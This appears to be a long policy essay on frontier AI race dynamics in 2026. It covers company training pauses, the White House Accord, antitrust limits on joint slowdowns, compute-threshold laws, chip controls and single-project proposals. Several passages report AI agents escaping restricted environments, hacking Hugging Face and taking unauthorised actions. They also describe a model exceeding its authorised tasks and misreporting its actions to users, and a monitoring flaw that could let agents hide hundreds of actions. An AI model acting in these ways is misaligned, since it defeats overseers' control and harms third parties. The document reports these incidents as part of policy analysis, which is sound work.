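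Even if the cluster of releases wasn't a coincidence, the companies may not have cut any tests. A company can hold back a finished model until a competitor releases one, so that it doesn't lose attention for long. Companies may also time releases with investors in mind. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It replaced a version that OpenAI had scrapped seven weeks earlier, so at least one model in the cluster was late. Clearer evidence of haste would be a release date that a company brought forward or a planned test that it dropped.

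Late safety reports are easier to document. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Both explanations depend on how a company labels a release, which gives it some room to avoid reporting.

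A late report doesn't prove that testing was late, because a company may finish the tests before it writes them up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the model's release and has sections on outside tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research, but prompt publication doesn't prove that testers had enough time.

### The pauses of 2026

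In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work or models at least five times.

| Developer | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its newest models for release | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
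| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks | Replaced after seven weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next flagship model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

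OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that companies take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. But several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). People leave companies for many reasons, so these departures are weak evidence about how OpenAI treats safety.

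Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training after two incidents it had reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The models involved were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, stopped work on new product features, and reassigned researchers who normally build new models to work on safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

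OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI also cut its models' internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

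The day before that announcement, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore know how long the September pause lasted, but are less sure whether it was long enough.

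At the end of September, OpenAI also withdrew its planned next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026). OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported its actions to users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

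Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

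Anthropic is using the pause partly to protect its models from theft. It trains sensitive models on isolated computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei wrote that smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

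### What rivals did during the pauses

The companies did not all stop at the same time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days after Anthropic disclosed its summer pause. Anthropic and Google each released a new flagship model in the seven weeks between the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its replacement. OpenAI had been training again for two months when Anthropic announced its November delay.

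These pauses are hard to reconcile with the most extreme race models, in which evenly matched rivals take no precautions. They fit better with models in which a small lead isn't decisive. In September, OpenAI led Anthropic by about seven weeks on one index of capability, and its 11-day pause was less than a quarter as long. Anthropic's six-week delay is a larger sacrifice, since it's about as long as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on another index in November. But it may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because some research continues during the delay and later stages of training may make up some of the time.

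OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that it has to make such decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety measures have significant costs and that slower progress would be worth them, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Neither statement quantifies these effects.

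Other explanations have little to do with concern for humanity. Four of the five cases in the table followed unauthorised behaviour by the companies' own models, or doubts about whether a model would stay within its tasks. A company in that position has reason to fear lawsuits, regulation and the loss of business customers, whoever its rivals are. Anthropic had its own incidents, so its summer pause isn't good evidence that it was copying OpenAI.

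OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A pause in training costs less when the freed chips can serve paying customers, although nothing on record shows that OpenAI paused for this reason.

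Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Having raised 81.3 billion dollars, it could afford to wait, and it had already sold its shares when investors learned of the delay. But even before the sale, Anthropic was planning to address the pace of development. In its roadmap of 19 October, it promised a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

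### Competing to be safer

Close rivals can also push each other to take more care. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a reason to look for them. However, the models were already public, so the results came too late to delay their release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also show the tester how far ahead its rival was. That information is most valuable when the two are close.

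Customers give developers another reason to compete on safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it advertised it as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means following its users' intentions. The Hugging Face incident had prompted OpenAI to design a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

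OpenAI designed this test and used the result to sell the model, so the result needs independent confirmation. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over the same kind of behaviour, which suggests that the problem had not been permanently solved. The withdrawal also suggests that competition for business customers can favour caution, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions.

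But advertising only shows what a company thinks its customers want, which may differ from what they buy. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was advertised as scoring higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost. If buyers care more about price and ability than safety, a developer that spends extra on safety may lose sales.

Developers also compete for staff. Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices make others want to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always then become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or count the cases, and his company benefits from the story.

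A leading company has more influence over the others, but Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's strategy of staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that the strategy encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. If even the best current safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, the gain in safety doesn't justify the faster race. He also worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, giving other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

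There is better evidence that companies copy each other's commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. But the companies still control what they offer, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the arrangement would remain voluntary until they published firm commitments.

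Written safety policies spread in a similar way. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its original policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so imitation was probably not the only cause. The later clauses about competitors suggest that companies can also follow each other in weakening their promises.

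Publishing safety research lets a competitor adopt a better method without discovering it first. Under its current policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Close competition therefore seems most likely to spread safety measures that are cheap, visible or attractive to customers, and least likely to spread those that take months to introduce.

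### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how OpenAI and Anthropic would have behaved in 2026 with fewer competitors or a larger lead. The nearest available comparison is with OpenAI's own past. OpenAI reportedly spent months testing GPT-4, which then led the field for about a year. In 2025, when rivals were close, it reportedly spent only days testing some models. This is consistent with close rivals shortening tests, but by then OpenAI also had more competitors and many more customers, had automated much of its testing, and was releasing models more often. These changes may also explain the shorter tests.

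Comparing many releases would not fully solve the problem, because longer testing also shrinks a developer's public lead. An outsider would see long tests alongside small leads and might conclude that close rivals make developers careful, even if the developer's true lead never changed.

The public record is also selective. Companies announce pauses because doing so makes them look responsible, and they have little reason to disclose skipped tests. Journalists and former employees are more likely to reveal a skipped test than to report a routine delay. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

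The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could collect better evidence by recording how long the company planned to test each model, how close its staff thought the nearest rival was, and whether the plan changed. These records could help researchers learn whether developers shorten tests when they think a rival is close. Researchers still could not separate the effect of perceived closeness from the effect of the number of rivals unless one changed while the other stayed the same.

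## Agreements, regulation and competition law

Each pause in 2026 bound only one company. From July, employees, chief executives and the White House all tried to get several developers to act together. By early December, the leading American companies had jointly promised audits and safety controls but had announced no joint limit on the speed of development.

### The letter and the three steps

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies began signing a public statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The statement bound nobody, because employees can't commit their employers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July statement, apparently this one, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

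*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Any company can take the first step on its own, as Anthropic did. Without evaluators, outsiders could hardly tell whether anyone was keeping a promise to slow down.

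The law firm Holland & Knight describes what an agreement between companies might contain. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The companies could also cap the computing power in a training run, or limit the use of AI to improve AI. Required tests would give the developer with the best safety methods an advantage in the race, because it would pass first, though training a model to pass the tests would also help. A cap on computing power would hold all developers to the same pace, however careful they were.

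*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Altman promised to have embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and suggested withholding new capabilities from release instead. Withholding releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

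Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. His argument is strongest for dangers that buyers can recognise and would suffer themselves.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to make a committee of independent directors responsible for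 making sure problems are fixed.

The companies will meet to set standards, but the Accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different strictness. The Accord also does not limit speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, safety requirements reduce the risk much less on their own than when combined with a common limit on speed.

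Of the nine developers within a year of the frontier in June, five signed, including all three that led in November. The four that did not sign are Chinese. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, matters to the race mainly because it sells chips to the others.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December, the companies accepted their first deadlines at a meeting with the president's AI task force. By the end of 2026, they are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their controls. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reports that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.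 Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has missed a deadline.

The task force, which Trump set up in October, has 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reports but doesn't want to hold developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards.

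The Accord is only weak evidence that a small group is easy to govern, because it requires so little. An audit takes money and staff time, but it needn't make a company fall behind in the race.

### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to a joint slowdown is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company makes no such agreement if it slows down alone or, in general, if it slows because it sees a rival doing so and expects that to continue. The unspoken restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model would therefore probably be lawful, but a written promise to do the same might not be.

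If developers have made an agreement, a court asks what it restricts. Suppose three developers would each have released a better model every eleven weeks, but they agree to wait twenty-two. Their customers then get half as many new models for the same subscription price. A court could treat this as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight explain that restricting output can mean limiting the quality or pace of production as well as the quantity.

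The court then chooses between two tests. Price fixing and bare limits on output are illegal per se, which means the court doesn't examine their actual effects. For restraints that are part of a legitimate collaboration, it applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A bare promise to slow down risks the stricter test.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on the premise that competition is good, so a court can't excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. The case for pacing closely resembles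 the engineers' argument. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, presumably because an industry would sell less after one. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. For instance, if two developers test each other's unreleased models, each may need to promise not to release its own model until the tests are over. This doctrine fits a few weeks' delay for a particular test much better than a year-long general slowdown.

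The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, instead of three times that amount. If a venture that had given notice cost 20 million subscribers $6 each, damages would be $120 million instead of $360 million.

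A joint laboratory for safety testing could qualify. But the Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's secrets or results. A promise to slow work on capabilities would restrict such research, so it would probably get no protection.

### Sharing a test and agreeing on a date

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents try to break out of their restricted environment when a task is impossible, and it tells two rivals how to test for this. One rival's model fails the test, so the company delays it by six weeks. The other's passes and comes out on time. The companies have shared a safety method, but each has still chosen its own release date. If they had instead agreed to release nothing before March, the second rival would have delayed its model too, even though it passed.

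American authorities have long accepted similar cooperation on computer security. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, suggests that the same approach could cover model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. The approach wouldn't necessarily cover agreements about capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

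Some useful safety information is also competitively sensitive. To explain why a test matters, a developer may have to reveal what its unreleased model can do, and rivals could then see how far ahead it is. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by giving detailed results only to the company concerned and a general description of the danger to the others.

John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have weakened their legal position by talking about a slowdown. They could have emphasised joint safety protocols instead, with slower releases only as a consequence. This would be easier to defend in court, but it would be a different agreement, because a protocol slows development only if some models fail it or the tests take a long time.

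### Exemption, guidance or cartel

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. These positions are compatible if the companies need an exemption to agree on the pace of development but not to talk about safety.

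FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspects large companies of wanting rules that keep newcomers out and permission to coordinate with each other. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Both Gomez and the companies asking for the exemption have commercial interests.

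The Justice Department has been more encouraging. Stanley Woodward, then leading its antitrust work, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company planning a collaboration can also ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, and several favoured guidance or such letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

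Official guidance can't stop customers from suing. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have filed a proposed class action over an alleged agreement to slow development, which they claim would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. According to Tom's Hardware, they accept that AI development should slow for safety but object to private companies arranging it among themselves. To win, they will have to show that an agreement exists. The three flagship releases within nine days in November make it hard to believe that any agreement was slowing releases.

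A law that set the pace of AI development would largely avoid the competition-law problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby jointly for legislation. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would pace frontier development and impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. But Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September, so such a federal law looks unlikely for now.

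### The car makers' agreement

A European case shows how companies can turn legitimate technical cooperation into a cartel without discussing prices. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros (about a billion dollars) over their cooperation with Daimler on cleaner diesel engines. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

The companies were developing systems that inject a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also assured each other that none would use the technology to clean exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission had never based a cartel decision solely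 on a restriction of technical development, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason.

The Commission accepted some of the companies' cooperation, namely a standard design for the AdBlue filler neck, joint discussion of quality standards for the fluid, and shared development of dosing software. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably share a test for escaping agents, but a promise about how far each would develop its models would be much riskier legally.

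The analogy is limited because the car makers agreed to protect the public less than they could, while a pacing agreement would be meant to protect it more. EU law can also exempt an agreement that improves products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction is indispensable. A court could therefore treat a pacing agreement more leniently than the car makers' agreement, though nobody has tested this.

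The case also shows a danger in safety standards that competitors write together. If six developers agree on a test and each knows that none of the others will do more, no company loses customers by stopping there, and the standard becomes a maximum. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose the laboratories to charges of manipulating quality. To avoid this, an agreement would have to set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it.

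### What a small number of parties changes

The car makers' arrangement involved only three corporate groups, which met regularly and kept it going for about five years. A few AI developers that talk to each other could perhaps sustain a slowdown in the same way. They could also sustain higher prices or weaker safeguards, and an outsider would have trouble telling which of these they had discussed.

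Verification is easier with fewer developers, but how much easier depends on who does the checking. If every developer inspects every other, three developers need 6 inspection arrangements and nine need 72. If one independent organisation inspects them all, the numbers are 3 and 9. Embedding evaluators from such an organisation could therefore make a larger group manageable, but would not make it easier to get every developer's consent.

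A small industry is also more likely to capture its regulator, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In August, the White House discussed oversight of frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that Washington was keeping the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The leading companies know their own models best, so officials will depend on them for information however many there are. But if several developers are nearly level, officials can compare their answers. If two developers finish a safety test in three weeks, a third can't easily claim that it takes six months.

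### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement to slow down delays the frontier only while its members stay ahead of every developer that hasn't joined. Suppose the leading developers halve their speed while an outsider three months behind keeps advancing at the leaders' old pace. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after six. By then, the leaders have delayed the frontier by three months, the same as their original lead.

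| Outsider's gap | Level after a complete pause | Level at half speed | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |

Slowing more gently makes the restraint last longer, but it doesn't increase the total delay the group can gain before an outsider catches up. In June, Meta was about six months behind the leaders. If it had kept going at full speed, an agreement among the others could have gained about six months of delay. Six equally capable outsiders would allow the same delay as one, since this calculation depends only on the closest outsider.

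Amodei hopes that slowing down might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the leaders and Chinese models about seven, so an agreement among closed American developers would not add that much time if the followers kept up the leaders' previous pace.

Followers might not keep up their pace if the leaders slowed down, because they would have less to copy. They learn from leaders which methods work, and can train their own models on the answers of leaders' models, a technique called distillation. Amodei wants to slow followers further by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

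These measures make it harder to bring China into an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* described the pacing proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and exclude the country from global governance. *China Daily* compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The American and Chinese governments did agree in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but reporting incidents requires far less trust than jointly limiting the speed of AI development.

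Open-weight models are a further problem, even when they don't take the lead, because a developer can't withdraw them after an incident as it could a closed model, and users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. An agreement to slow the frontier therefore delays new dangers but doesn't reduce the danger from models that anyone can already download.

### Laws with a size threshold

Legislators can bind developers without their consent and without limiting how many there are. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 all apply to developers above a size threshold, so a newcomer that grows large enough is covered automatically, whereas it would have to choose to join the Accord.

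California places the heaviest duties on developers that have both trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than 500 million dollars in a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on how they have applied it to new models. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The revenue condition partly answers Ferguson's worry about moats, since a start-up doesn't face the full cost of compliance until it has large sales.

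The EU sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and protect it from theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, including Chinese companies and companies that publish their models' parameters. The Commission can impose fines and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

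DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls far below California's threshold and, on Epoch AI's estimate, 3% below the European one. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but someone first has to notice its capabilities. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computation, so any fixed threshold will gradually miss more of them.

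The Californian, New York and European rules may slow a developer indirectly by making it finish certain tests, though they set no maximum speed. They also reduce what it can gain by skipping those tests, because its competitors have to do comparable work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, calls for a federal law that would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation and replace state rules on those safety matters. A single national standard would be easier to follow, but companies would then have only one legislature to influence.

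### Chips as a point of control

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than AI development. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those sold outside China, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Governments that control exports from these companies can affect developers in many countries, however many developers there are.

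A government could bar certain buyers from getting advanced chips, as the United States has done with China to varying degrees since 2022. It could also make sales conditional, for example by requiring large buyers to register their data centers, report their biggest training runs and admit inspectors. If a developer broke the rules, the government could stop its next delivery. Chip makers couldn't safely arrange this among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to restrict sales would raise the same antitrust problem as an agreement between developers. They would also lose revenue.

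The control is strongest at the very top, where a developer needs a constant supply of new chips to keep up with its rivals. It is much weaker against followers. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, just over 3,000 H100s could do the estimated computation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 90 days. Those chips would be about 0.02% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can take far more computation than the final run, but even ten times as many chips would be only 0.2%.

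Chip controls don't take back chips that suppliers have already delivered, and buyers can rent computing power abroad or smuggle in hardware. The controls could still lengthen a slowdown by keeping a follower from catching up with the leaders, but they would be unlikely to stop it from reaching the leaders' current capability some months later.

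## Proposals to merge development into one project

Agreements and laws leave several developers in place, and each still has to watch the others. A single project would have no domestic rivals. Its supporters disagree about who should own it and what it is for, since some want safer AI and others want their country to get ahead.

### Governments, companies and coalitions

The best-known proposal for a government project is mainly about speed. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for urgency on the grounds that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the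 free world's survival would be at stake (according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

Such a program needn't absorb any company. If the government built its own laboratory alongside the existing ones, the number of developers would rise by one. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise treat consolidation and a public developer as separate remedies in their model.

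Other writers want public control because they distrust the present owners. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, points out that no private company may own nuclear weapons and wants similar control over AI. However, a government could nationalise three laboratories and still let them compete. Adam Thierer, who opposes government control of any kind, writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership.

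Companies could also merge. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging this in 2013, but none of today's leading developers appears to have proposed it. Competition law would make a full merger difficult without the government's support. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a much smaller step, a shared standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

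Several governments could instead share a project. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about an international equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The blog New Savanna (2026) also quotes him as saying that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be useless unless the world agreed on at least minimum standards. Fortune (2026) reports that in April he described his company as one of several leading developers, including Chinese laboratories, and called for more international cooperation on safety.

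The philosopher William MacAskill has developed a version in which a coalition of democratic countries, including the United States, sponsors and oversees the project. His notes on it for the research organisation Forethought include *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he explored the idea mainly as a safer alternative to a project run by the United States alone, not necessarily as the ideal. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue this work.

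### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer can also reduce the number of competitors by withdrawing. OpenAI promised to do so in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

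The promise is attractive because it requires neither a law nor the whole industry's consent, and it would take effect when the danger is greatest. In Gan's model, two evenly matched developers are much less dangerous than three.

The promise is hard to apply when developers are nearly level. If two developers are six weeks apart, both are likely to reach the two-year trigger at about the same time, and neither can be sure which will finish first. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether its rival was careful enough to deserve help. The decision would be easier if OpenAI were far behind, but dropping out would then do little to relieve the pressure on the leaders.

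In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles without this promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it continues. Such collaboration could include a joint pause, but the principles don't commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so the status of the promise is unclear.

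Altman's stated reason for spreading AI widely is also hard to reconcile with a single project. Euronews quotes him as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. But The Decoder points out that his principles are about giving users access to AI and don't call for many competing providers. A single company could provide that access by selling AI to everyone while still controlling all of it.

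### The race at home and the race with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. They mostly use "Western project" to mean an American one.

A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete for chips and promotion. This could make development much safer if the companies would otherwise race without limits. If regulation would restrain them anyway, the gain in safety would be smaller, and the merger would also end their competition to look safer than each other.

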